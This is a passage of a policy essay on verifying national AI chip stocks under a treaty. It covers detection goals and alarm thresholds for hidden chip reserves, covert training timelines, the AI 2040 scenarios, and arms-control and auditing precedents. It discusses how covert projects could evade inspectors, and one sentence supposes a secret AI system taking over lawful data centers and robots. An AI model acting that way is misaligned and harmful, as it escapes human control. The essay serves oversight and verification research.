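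GDP may therefore be a reasonable guide to how hard a country is to search, though a poor guide to how many chips it has lost. But the difficulty of searching large economies is a reason against giving them a higher detection goal. Where inspectors are less likely to find hidden chips by searching, they depend more on the register, and a higher goal would weaken the better of their two checks by loosening the standard for the register.

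The effect probably matters only for small sites. Any country has few enough steady 10 MW loads that analysts could examine all of them on satellite images. A hidden reserve also has to be fairly large to be useful, so it would need many small sites, and inspectors only have to find one. If 10,000 H100e were split across ten sites of 1,000, the inspectors' chance of finding at least one site in a year would rise to 89% in Malaysia but would still be under 3% in the United States.

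Inspectors could also search the larger country harder. Equal odds of finding a hidden site would take 35,000 visits a year there, which even at $10,000 a visit would cost $350 million, a lot for an inspectorate but very little compared with the value of the American chip stock. In practice, inspectors would start with tips, permits and sales records instead of choosing buildings at random. How much they could learn from these sources depends more on how open a country is than on how rich it is. Outsiders can learn about an American data center from local newspapers and company filings, but would find much less about one in a smaller state with a controlled press. Small sites leave less evidence in any country because fewer people work there.

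### What a hidden stock could train

The time a training run takes depends on the number of operations, the number of chips and how much of their rated speed the chips achieve, which engineers call utilization:

time = operations ÷ (H100e × 989 trillion per second × utilization)

At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100e perform about 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so they reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The same formula gives these times for other stocks:

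| Hidden stock | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 H100e | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 500,000 H100e | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 6 days |

The MIRI draft says 16 H100e would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, while the table says five. The draft's figure is lower because it corresponds to the chips running at their full rated speed at 16-bit precision, or half their rated speed at 8-bit. At that speed, they would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring of training would begin under the draft.

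A hidden stock of 10,000 H100e could complete a run of 10^26 operations in ten months, so inspectors who aim to find it within a year would be too slow to stop the run. With 100,000 H100e, the run would take less than a month. A detection goal therefore needs a deadline as well as a quantity. The deadline should be shorter for larger stocks, though these are also easier to find.

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and noted that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov replied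 that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. Both points seem right. In a month, a hidden reserve of 100,000 H100e could train many of the models just behind the best of 2026, though it might not be enough to train the best one.

That comparison understates how much compute a covert project would need, because it counts only the final training run and not the experiments before it. Developers test many designs and datasets on a smaller scale, and some large runs fail. If the experiments took ten times as much compute as the final run, 100,000 H100e would need nearly 11 months for the whole project instead of 29 days. The true multiple is hard for outsiders to know. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a laboratory allocates its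 compute, which would help negotiators estimate it. The multiple would also vary with the project's aims. A government could skip most of the experiments by copying a published method, but it would have to do its own if it wanted to overtake everyone else.

A covert project also needs chips to run the model once it is trained. Some critics of the AI Futures Project's scenario, discussed below, worry more about this use than about training. One very uncertain estimate puts the human brain at about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of one H100. If software ever became as efficient as a brain, 100,000 hidden H100e could do as much thinking as 100,000 people working around the clock. Nobody knows whether or when that will happen, but limiting only training runs would not prevent it.

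### How quickly the requirement falls

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 H100e to train in a month in 2026 would take about 17,000 in 2027, 2,800 in 2028 and 460 in 2029. Satellite detection gets unreliable below 10,000 H100e, and the number needed would fall below that after about 15 months, or about 25 months if efficiency improved threefold a year.

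Running models is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year, although cheaper hardware accounts for some of the decline.

A detection goal in H100e would have to fall just as quickly to keep covering the same capability, and inspectors would soon be unable to meet it. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail. Inspectors can still track new chips from the factory at lower thresholds, because they follow each chip individually.

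These rates come from years when companies were spending enormous sums on research, so an agreement that restricted research would presumably lower them. Some techniques also help only in very large runs, so a small covert project could not use all the gains. And a capability that is alarming in 2026 may be less so in 2029 if defenders have much better systems by then.

On the other hand, AI now does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to speed up progress even if training runs don't get much larger, according to ifeng's *Anthropic says most Claude models this year trained on under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). He said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some capable models, and that it had left a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended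 a threshold of 10^25. A hidden stock of 10,000 H100e could perform that many operations in a month.

### If lawful compute keeps growing

A hidden reserve may be much less dangerous if everyone else has far more chips. *AI 2040: Plan A* takes this view. The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation to governments. In it, the United States and China put nearly all AI chips into data centers that each side can monitor, and require companies to publish their research. They then let AI advance under a shared limit on capabilities. The limit holds AI at about the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

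One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. About half of the world's total is being used for AI research and development. The project falls so far behind that it would not reach superintelligence until about 2044, by one reader's interpretation. Without an agreement, the leading companies would have reached it in about 2031. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that such a project stays hidden and moves fast enough to win at less than 10%, and argues that a government would therefore not think it worth trying.

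A critic replied that China might see slowing the United States down as worthwhile in itself. China could then sign the agreement and run a covert project anyway, since it would benefit from the American slowdown even if the project failed. The project's low chance of success is therefore not much of a deterrent unless discovery would have serious consequences for China.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the agreement could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute. Alexander's figure is therefore close to the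 pessimistic end of that range. The supplement's median is about 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find them later. That is three times as many as in the scenario's own branch and about 0.75% of the world total of 200 million, which would mean governments track a little over 99%. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with the scenario's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, similarly say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that states could declare.

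Alexander also writes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in monitored sites. This seems to confuse China's total with the world's, because the supplement's percentages refer to the world's compute. If China still had about 10% of the world total, as customs records suggest it does now, 1.5 million H100e would be 7.5% of its chips, and the upper end of the range would be 14%. For the United States, with 72% of the total, 1.5 million would be about 1%. A percentage tolerance that sounds strict for the world could therefore be impossible for one state to meet and easy for another.

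None of these percentages has been measured. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan relies on states' initial declarations and on verification systems that do not exist yet.

The scenario's claim that a small project falls far behind depends mainly on how much it can learn from everyone else. Chips are hard to steal from a monitored data center, but algorithms spread easily, and under this plan companies would have to publish them. Suppose the covert project's stock stays fixed and it can use every improvement in efficiency. It will match what the lawful world can do at the start of the agreement once better algorithms have made up for its shortage of chips:

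years behind = log(lawful compute ÷ hidden compute) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

With 200 million lawful H100e, the formula gives these delays:

| Yearly gain that reaches the project | 1.5 million hidden | 500,000 hidden | 100,000 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.7 years | 3.3 years | 4.2 years |
| Threefold | 4.5 years | 5.5 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.5-fold | 12 years | 15 years | 19 years |

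These delays are rough estimates and probably somewhat too short. The agreement begins about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, so to reach it the project would have to surpass what the lawful world can do on the agreement's first day. Even so, at recent rates of progress, a project with 500,000 H100e would be only a few years behind. To keep it ten years behind, the progress reaching it would have to be less than about 1.8-fold a year.

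The AI Futures Project knows this, and its plan has regulators slow down algorithmic research so that most progress comes from adding chips. The group hoped that compulsory publication would help, since companies have less reason to look for discoveries they can't keep to themselves. One author has since conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators. According to the scenario, some advances also don't spread easily, such as large collections of training tasks and software designed for particular hardware. But a participant in a LessWrong discussion of the plan doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, because governments are much better at controlling physical objects than ideas.

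The table also shows the effect of a stricter detection goal. Cutting the hidden stock from 1.5 million H100e to 100,000 delays the project by only about a year and a half if efficiency improves sixfold a year, but by nearly seven years if it improves 1.5-fold. Counting chips more precisely therefore helps most in an agreement that also restrains research.

A small share of the world's compute holds the project back less once the shared limit takes effect. If lawful companies stop at the level of top human experts and wait for several years, a covert project that doesn't stop can overtake them with far fewer chips. The lawful world's larger stock would still help, because it would run millions or billions of AI workers that could look for the project and defend against whatever it built. But another participant in the discussion argued that a more capable secret system might find ways to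 take over lawful data centers and robots, which would not exist if the world had stopped building them.

### If lawful compute shrinks

The hidden share is a less useful measure of the danger under an agreement that halts production of AI hardware or requires dismantling it. The scenario includes a much stricter alternative, Plan S, under which governments shut down AI development for longer. In the same discussion, a scenario co-author argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain one under Plan S, if the world had dismantled its chip factories. In that case, by 2040 the project might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while nobody else had the hardware to respond.

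With those gains, 100,000 chips could do what 1 million to 10 million could do with 2030 methods. That is at most 5% of the scenario's 200 million H100e in 2029, so the project would still be short of what the leading companies had before the shutdown. But it would have years to catch up and no competition. A tolerance of 1% of the remaining lawful chips would be a poor guide to danger, because the hidden chips would be just as capable if the lawful stock fell by half.

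Chip failures and discovery could both hinder the project. A skeptic in the discussion said that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use. If they fail at a steady rate with an average life of five years, only about 13,500 of the 100,000 would still work after ten. Five years may be too pessimistic, since companies often replace working chips with newer ones that are cheaper to run. But a project that can't buy replacements will shrink, so a hidden reserve would be most dangerous in the first years of a ban. The skeptic also thought that spies had a more than 70% chance of discovering the project, and that states alarmed enough to dismantle their own factories would probably bomb it.

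If companies stop publishing research, a covert project has to use much of its compute to run its own experiments. Some people in the discussion want governments to restrict the spread of AI research for this reason. One reply was that if the American and Chinese governments kept watching each other's laboratories, both would still learn of any very efficient algorithm and could run it in secret. Restricting publication would hinder companies and smaller states more than the two governments with the most chips to hide.

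The MIRI draft is somewhere between the two plans. It would prohibit large training runs but let declared chips keep running under supervision. If inspectors found a covert project, other states could still use their data centers to respond, so the declared chips would retain some value as a deterrent. That value would depend on how quickly those states could restart training, and a covert project that had already been running for a year would have a head start.

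### Whose share counts

The argument for Plan A depends on the covert project's share of the world's lawful compute, not on the share of its own country's chips that a government has hidden. If 500,000 hidden H100e are tolerable because the world has 200 million, they are about equally tolerable in China, the United States or Malaysia. The argument supports raising the detection goal as the world's stock grows, provided that algorithms don't improve faster than the stock grows. It gives no reason to set a higher goal for states with larger economies.

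A state's own stock could matter in one way. A government with 144 million monitored H100e could expel the inspectors and use those chips for whatever it wanted, so 500,000 hidden chips would add little to its power. The same 500,000 would give a state with no other chips a large AI project it could not otherwise have. On this reasoning, a hidden reserve changes less in a large state, and inspectors could worry about it less.

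If a state expelled the inspectors, other governments would notice at once and could respond. A hidden reserve is useful because they wouldn't know about it, and that advantage doesn't shrink when the state also has a large declared stock. A large state with a leading AI industry would probably also get more out of the hidden chips, just as skilled bomb designers get more out of plutonium. That is a reason to set a lower detection goal for such a state.

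## What fairness requires, and how treaties have shared out limits

The danger of a hidden reserve gives inspectors no reason to be more lenient with large states. But governments have to agree to the rule, and they may refuse to sign if they expect unfair treatment. Large states can argue that a flat alarm threshold is unfair because inspectors would accuse them far more often than small states whose records are no better. Small states can reply that letting the tolerance grow with size is unfair to everyone else.

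### Why large states want a higher alarm threshold

Most people accept that nobody should be blamed for failing to do the impossible. A state that starts with years of unrecorded chip sales can't produce a perfect register in 120 days, however honest its government is. This principle supports a generous alarm threshold in the first years for any state with a lot of old chips. It gives less support to a permanently generous threshold, because chips can be counted and the records should improve. It doesn't support a higher detection goal, because hidden chips are just as dangerous when they are hard to find.

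Large states could also complain that they are constantly accused. In the earlier example of 10 million chips split among 100 companies with independent errors of 0.5%, the standard deviation of the national error, σ, was 5,000 chips. In a state with 100,000 chips and the same percentage error in its national total, σ would be 50. Suppose inspectors subtract the losses they expect and investigate any further shortfall of more than 1,000 chips. Even if neither state hid any chips, the large state would set off a false alarm in 42% of balances, and the small state almost never would. With a balance every 90 days, as in the MIRI draft, the large state would have about an 89% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

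Negotiators could treat honest states alike by setting one false-alarm rate and deriving each state's threshold from it. At a rate of 5%, the threshold would be about 8,225 chips in the large state and 82 in the small one. This seems to be the large states' hardest argument to answer, but it supports scaling the threshold with error, not with GDP, which plays no part in the calculation. The chip stock matters only through its effect on σ.

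A threshold set this way can also be too strict for small states. Eighty-two H100e would need about a year to perform 10^24 operations, so an international investigation into 83 missing chips would waste inspectors' time. A minimum threshold of a few hundred chips for every state would avoid this, much as US nuclear regulators let plants ignore differences under 25 grams.

### What other states would give up

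A false alarm mostly hurts the state under inspection, while a missed diversion hurts everyone else. A large state can therefore offer to put up with more false alarms, but it can't accept a higher risk of missed diversions on other states' behalf.

In the example, a threshold of 8,225 chips would leave a 36% chance of missing the removal of 10,000 chips from the large state. Lowering the threshold to 1,775 would cut that chance to 5%, but 36% of honest balances would then set off an alarm. Treating the inspected states equally therefore conflicts with protecting the other states equally. By the 3.29 rule, an agreement with a detection goal of 10,000 chips can do both only if σ is no more than about 3,040. The large state could meet that limit if each of its 100 companies reduced its error from 0.5% to 0.3%, which seems a modest improvement. Meeting it would be much harder if all the companies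 relied on the same faulty registry.

Another way to ease the conflict is to reduce the harm that false alarms cause. Suppose inspectors keep the threshold at 1,775, but an alarm leads only to a second, more accurate check based on different evidence, such as sellers' records. If that check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips, only 1.8% of honest balances would end in an accusation, and inspectors would still catch 90% of removals of that size. The two checks have to be independent, because a second look at the same faulty registry would add little. A large state has good reason to want a high threshold if exporters cut off its chip supply after one bad balance, but much less reason if inspectors only come back to count again.

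Other states will also notice that a tolerance proportional to GDP would be largest for the United States and China, the two countries whose covert projects they have most reason to fear. The US tolerance would be about 70 times Malaysia's. This is a strong objection to scaling the detection goal or the permitted allowance, but a weaker one to scaling the alarm threshold, provided that the detection goal stays fixed and inspectors have other ways to meet it.

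A threshold based on σ also rewards bad records. If the large state's companies let their errors grow from 0.5% to 1%, its threshold would double to 16,450 chips. A government that wanted to hide chips would have a reason to neglect its register, and one that had spent money on a good register would get a lower threshold. If every state's threshold were instead calculated from the same assumed error, say 0.3% per company, a state with careless records would have more alarms, not a higher threshold.

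Large states can also best afford to keep good records. A registry has fixed costs, such as software, lawyers and a central office. If these came to $2 million a year, that would be $100 per chip in a state with 20,000 chips and 20 cents per chip in a state with 10 million. Where private companies own the chips, the government may have limited power to search those companies. This is a real difficulty, but it depends more on a state's laws than on its size.

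### What small and poor states could claim

The United Nations Charter names the sovereign equality of its members as a founding principle. Applying that principle to chips would mean giving every state the same detection goal and the same allowance, as with the flat exemption in the IAEA's model agreement. The principle applies less clearly to alarm thresholds, because two states under the same rule can have different thresholds if their errors differ.

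Equal allowances are also flawed, because states can combine them. If every state could leave 10,000 H100e undeclared, a bloc of 20 friendly governments could pool 200,000, while a single country with more people than the whole bloc would be limited to 10,000. An agreement with equal allowances would therefore need to forbid states from transferring or pooling their exempt chips, as the MIRI draft does for individual owners.

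Populous poor countries might prefer equal shares per person. If an agreement allowed 1 million H100e to stay undeclared worldwide and divided them by population, India would get about 177,000 and the United States about 42,000. This would correct for rich countries having bought most of the chips first, but it would also let India's government keep many times the quantity that inspectors are trying to find. The moral case for per-person shares is about access to the benefits of computing, which undeclared chips provide poorly. The argument makes more sense for declared chips, which hospitals and universities can use under inspection.

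An allowance proportional to each state's existing chip stock would turn the United States' early lead into a permanent legal advantage, because most of the world's AI chips are there. A state that planned to build its first large data centers in 2030 would be bound by rules based on its position in 2026.

A small state may have a poor record of accounting for chips for reasons partly outside its control. If smugglers route chips through Malaysia because Chinese companies will pay for them, Malaysia's shortfall comes partly from demand elsewhere. Money and customs officers would help Malaysia more than a higher alarm threshold for states on smuggling routes, which would loosen the check in the places where chips are most likely to go missing.

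### Battleships in proportion to existing fleets

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-known arms agreement with openly unequal limits. Article IV, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited the total weight of each power's replacement capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Article VII did the same for aircraft carriers.

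| Power | Capital ships, tons | As a share of the US limit | Aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

These limits were not proportional to the countries' GDP. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, when the talks began Japan had 55% as many capital ships as the United States but 18% of its GDP. A limit based on GDP would have given Japan about 94,500 tons. Its actual limit was more than three times that, close to what a limit based on its existing fleet would have given it.

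Economic size mattered in a different way, because it determined what would happen without a treaty. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who headed the Japanese delegation, saw that a lower limit could work in Japan's favor if it also made the Americans cut their fleet. His chief naval aide drew the opposite conclusion from America's industrial power, and thought Japan should prepare as thoroughly as possible for a war he thought inevitable. Japanese planners had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, or 367,500 tons. Japan settled for 60% in a package that included Article XIX, under which the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

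Although the treaty gave the powers different totals, none could build a capital ship of more than 35,000 tons or put a gun of more than 16 inches on one. Setting the same limit for each cluster of chips would be similar. The treaty also limited other warships to 10,000 tons each without limiting their number. The powers then competed in building cruisers just under that size, and the United States, Britain and Japan had to agree on totals for them in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. A rule that exempts small clusters of chips but sets no national total could lead to the same kind of competition.

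Japan came to see the ratio as an insult as well as a military handicap. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The Japanese ambassador said that Japan would discard half its navy in return for a "common maximum limit" with the United States and Britain, according to *Naval Treaty Denounced*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. US Secretary of State Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, described the dispute as one between "equality of armament" and "equality of security", which he thought countries could have with fleets of different sizes. In London, The Spectator doubted in *The Denounced Treaty* (1935) that Japan wanted only the "equality in defence" it claimed, and predicted that the Americans would build up to their full limit in response. Japan left the next naval conference in January 1936. A Japanese spokesman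 quoted in Papers Past's *Naval Policy* blamed the other delegations for refusing a common upper limit. The Washington limits ended that December, after almost 15 years.

The ratio gave the treaty's opponents in Japan a grievance that anyone could understand, but it was not the only reason Japan left. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations, so it might have abandoned an equal treaty too. A table in which the United States is allowed to lose 100,000 chips and India 10,000 would give opponents of a chip treaty in India a similar grievance.

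The naval treaty scaled lawful holdings, meaning ships that everyone could see. The United States and Britain could argue that they needed more ships because they had more coastline and longer trade routes to defend, but no state can argue that it needs more unaccounted chips. The treaty allowed no state any undeclared battleships. It also had no inspectors, and both Italy and Japan built cruisers heavier than the limit. The naval ratios are a precedent for giving large states higher ceilings on declared chips, if an agreement sets such ceilings. They do not support a larger detection goal for those states, and they suggest that states which accept a lower number will want something in return.

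### Ozone and shares per person

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, sets a per-person limit. Under Article 5, a developing country could delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kg of the main controlled chemicals per person each year, with each chemical weighted by how much it damages ozone. During the delay, the country could not go above 0.3 kg per person. Its later cuts started from its average use in 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower.

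The threshold of 0.3 kg per person separated countries by how much they already used, not by the size of their economies. The United States was using more than 1 kg per person in the mid-1980s, so developing countries could argue that rich ones had caused the problem. But the threshold allowed a large total in a populous country. With about 1.1 billion people, China could have used 330,000 metric tons a year, slightly more than the United States was using in 1986.

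Other countries could accept that for two reasons that don't apply to hidden chips. First, a ton of these chemicals does about the same damage wherever it's released, and the damage builds up slowly as emissions from around the world mix in the atmosphere. No government gains power over its neighbors by using its full share. With chips, 300,000 H100e in one government's hands are much more dangerous than 1,500 in each of 200 countries. Second, the delay was temporary, and countries had to report what they used during it.

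The protocol therefore scaled lawful consumption and the time allowed for compliance. The closest equivalent for chips would be to allow poor states a fair share of declared compute and more time to set up a register. This precedent could also justify a higher alarm threshold for the first few years, but it would not justify letting a populous state keep more undeclared chips.

The ozone treaty's treatment of costs may be more useful. China and India joined only in 1991 and 1992, after the other parties had agreed in London to create a fund that would pay the extra costs of compliance in developing countries. Industrialized countries contribute to the fund according to the United Nations scale of assessments, which is based mainly on national income, so larger economies generally pay more. In 1992 the parties also adopted a list of responses to non-compliance that starts with assistance,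 including help with collecting and reporting data, and ends with suspending a country's rights under the treaty. If a state's chip records are poor because it lacks the staff, such assistance seems a better answer than a larger tolerance.

### The same ceiling for unequal economies

New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that was in force from 2011 to 2026, set the same limits for both countries. Each could have 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. The American economy was about ten times the size of Russia's when they signed, and the United States had more than twice as many people.

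The United States had itself insisted on equality earlier, even though it was the richer country. The 1972 SALT I agreement froze land-based missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. Other American advantages, such as more bombers, made up for the difference, but the unequal numbers were still hard to defend at home. Congress disliked how they looked and passed a resolution asking that future treaties not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union.

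New START also gave each side equal inspection rights, with up to 18 inspections a year however many bases the other side had. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, similar to a chip's serial number, and inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads. The treaty gave neither side a margin for missing missiles. Missiles, like chips, are separate items, and there were few enough to account for each one.

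This precedent is limited because the two arsenals were already about the same size, so an equal ceiling took little from either side. China's arsenal was much smaller, and its government refused to join three-way talks until the other two had made deep cuts. The United States and China are not close to parity in computing. An equal ceiling on declared chips would require enormous cuts by the United States alone, and its government would probably reject it. An equal goal for detecting hidden chips would not require any country to give up declared ones.

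New START also left out the thousands of warheads that each country kept in storage or on shorter-range systems, since its limits covered deployed long-range weapons. This lawful uncounted stock was much larger than any likely cheating. An AI agreement would have a similar gap if it set a strict detection goal for hidden accelerators but left out gaming cards, although gaming cards are much harder to use for the forbidden purpose than stored warheads are.

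The treaty equalized lawful holdings and inspection effort because a warhead does the same damage whichever country launches it. That reasoning also supports the same detection goal for chips in every country. But inspection effort should not be equal for chips, because inspectors making a fixed number of visits find less in a country with more data centers.

### Equal caps on chip imports

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the only one of these precedents that concerns AI chips. It measured them in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The rule gave each middle-tier country 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to its text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* converts this to 49,901 H100e and puts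 the cost at roughly $1.25 billion.

The tier included India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland as well as Yemen. India has about 1.45 billion people, so its allocation came to one H100e for every 29,000 people. Iceland, in the same tier, has fewer than 400,000 people, so it could have had one for every eight. Buying the full allocation would have cost Iceland nearly 4% of a year's GDP and India about 0.03%, so in practice the cap would have limited India but not Iceland.

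Countries and companies could exceed the basic allocation in several ways, none of which depended directly on the size of the country. The US government could double a country's allocation in return for assurances from that country's government. A company based in a middle-tier country could apply for a special status that allowed it up to about 320,000 H100e by the end of 2027 if it met strict security requirements. American cloud companies with a similar status could put up to 7% of their computing capacity in any one middle-tier country. For Google, with around 5 million H100e, that would be 350,000, or seven times the host country's basic allocation. The rule allowed more chips to those who accepted more oversight and to companies that were already large.

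ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, criticized the cap before the rule appeared. Its *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) argued that officials would misjudge demand. A friendly country such as Singapore might need twice its cap, and foreign suppliers would fill the gap. ITIF also expected governments to campaign for higher caps, and warned that developing countries with low ones might turn to China. It preferred to control the few clusters with 100,000 or more chips and ignore national totals.

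Harithas, who wrote the CSIS analysis, thought the cap would hurt Malaysia most and India next. Developers in Malaysia planned about 3.5 gigawatts of data centers by 2027, nearly half of it suited to the newest Nvidia chips. At 1 kilowatt per H100e, that half could power about 1.7 million H100e, or 35 times the basic allocation. India was planning about 3 gigawatts. These are the clearest cases of a flat cap that didn't fit countries' unequal plans. A cap based on GDP would also have fit Malaysia badly, because it planned more capacity than India with an economy only about a tenth the size. CSIS proposed a new tier with higher allocations for countries that had already invested heavily and would do more to enforce export controls, and proposed reviewing the numbers every year.

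CSIS also pointed out that the cap would cover fewer physical chips as they got faster, from 50,000 H100s to about 13,200 of the processors in Nvidia's GB300 servers. This is a reasonable complaint from a buyer who wants to keep up with the leaders. It carries less weight in a debate about danger, because the cap still allows the same total computing capacity, and better algorithms make each unit of it more useful.

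Other objections were about status. *The AI Diffusion Framework* said that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from telling it that it may not try. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* noted that the tiers split the European Union's single market, with Poland, Austria and the Baltic states in the middle tier. Rhodium also warned that American attempts to ration compute would run into diplomatic trouble if governments came to see compute as a universal right. None of these critics asked for a cap in proportion to GDP. They objected most to one government setting limits for others while exempting itself and its closest allies.

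In a separate compliance analysis, CSIS also questioned whether the US agency in charge could keep a current record of how much of each country's quota remained. It expected companies to apply before they had firm orders, just to hold a place. A tolerance set as a percentage of a state's chip stock would also depend on accurate records, because inspectors would need to know the size of the stock to work out how large a discrepancy to accept.

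None of this was tested, because the Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". The announcement did not object to equal caps within a tier. The department did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The replacement regulation also sets a flat threshold. Exporters need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100e, to companies based in China or other countries under a US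 arms embargo. The threshold applies to each data center, or group of linked data centers, in any country.

The 2025 cap applied to lawful imports, so officials were to count only the chips they had licensed for each country since the start of 2025. If a country imported 40,000 H100e and then lost track of 10,000, its total would still be 40,000, under the cap. The rule is therefore a precedent for treating unequal states equally when limiting what they may buy, and its reception suggests that excluded states will resent such limits.

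### Errors that auditors accept

Financial auditing is the clearest case of a tolerance that grows with size. Auditors look for material mistakes, meaning those large enough to change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts, rather than for every mistake. They often start with a rule of thumb, such as 5% of profit before tax or 0.5% to 1% of revenue. A $1 million mistake would matter a great deal in a company with a profit of $2 million and hardly at all in one with a profit of $20 billion.

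Some auditors let the tolerance grow more slowly than the company. A formula associated with the accounting firm KPMG is

materiality = 1.84 × (assets or revenue, whichever is greater)^(2/3)

For a company with $1 billion in revenue and less than that in assets, this gives a tolerance of $1.84 million. For one with $100 billion in revenue, it gives about $40 million. The second company's revenue is 100 times as large, but its tolerance is only about 22 times as large, so the tolerance falls from 0.18% of revenue to 0.04%.

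Auditors accept larger errors in the accounts of larger companies, which makes auditing the closest precedent for scaling an alarm threshold. They do this because the harm from an error is relative. An investor who owns 1% of a company cares how large the error is in proportion to the company's value. But a state worried about a secret AI project cares how many chips the project has, and the harm is no smaller when the other state has many more chips elsewhere. The auditing precedent therefore can't support a detection goal that grows with the economy.

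Auditors of a group of companies also set a lower materiality for each subsidiary than for the group as a whole, so that small errors across subsidiaries don't add up to one that is too large for the group. An AI agreement could likewise set a lower tolerance for each data center than for the state as a whole, which would close the gap left when each site has its own goal and the state has none.

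Even in auditing, a percentage alone does not determine whether an error matters. In 1999 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, published Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 because some companies were treating any error under 5% as harmless. The staff accepted a percentage as a first step but wrote that relying exclusively on one "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

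According to the bulletin, a small error can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations, raises managers' pay or conceals an unlawful transaction. Whether the item can be measured precisely or only estimated also matters. These considerations apply fairly well to chips. If 2,000 of the newest accelerators disappear from a single laboratory with military contracts, inspectors should worry more than if 20,000 old ones are missing from hundreds of bankrupt companies, even if only the larger number exceeds the alarm threshold. And since chips can be counted exactly, a government has less excuse for a discrepancy in its register than a company has for a bad estimate of its future pension costs.

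Intent also matters. The SEC staff warned that companies may not make deliberate errors just because the errors are small, and that deliberate misstatements can break the law on accurate bookkeeping even when they are immaterial. Under an AI agreement with a similar rule, an alarm threshold of 8,225 chips would not entitle a government to take 8,000. If inspectors found that officials had falsified the entries for 50 chips, they could treat that as a violation whatever the state's size.

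## Rival rules applied to the same four states

A rule that sounds fair in general can give odd results for particular states. The table below applies five rules to four invented states, using illustrative figures. L is a very large economy with most of the chips, C is a large economy with a fifth as many as L, I is a big developing country, and H is a small, rich country that hosts foreign companies' data centers.

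The flat rule uses the 10,000 H100e from earlier examples. The GDP and square-root rules start from 100,000 for L, the same amount L gets under the 1% rule, so these three rules differ only in what they give the other states.

| Rule | L | C | I | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chip stock, H100e* | *10 million* | *2 million* | *200,000* | *500,000* |
| *GDP* | *$30 trillion* | *$20 trillion* | *$4 trillion* | *$0.5 trillion* |
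| Flat | 10,000 (0.1% of stock) | 10,000 (0.5%) | 10,000 (5%) | 10,000 (2%) |
| 1% of stock | 100,000 (1%) | 20,000 (1%) | 2,000 (1%) | 5,000 (1%) |
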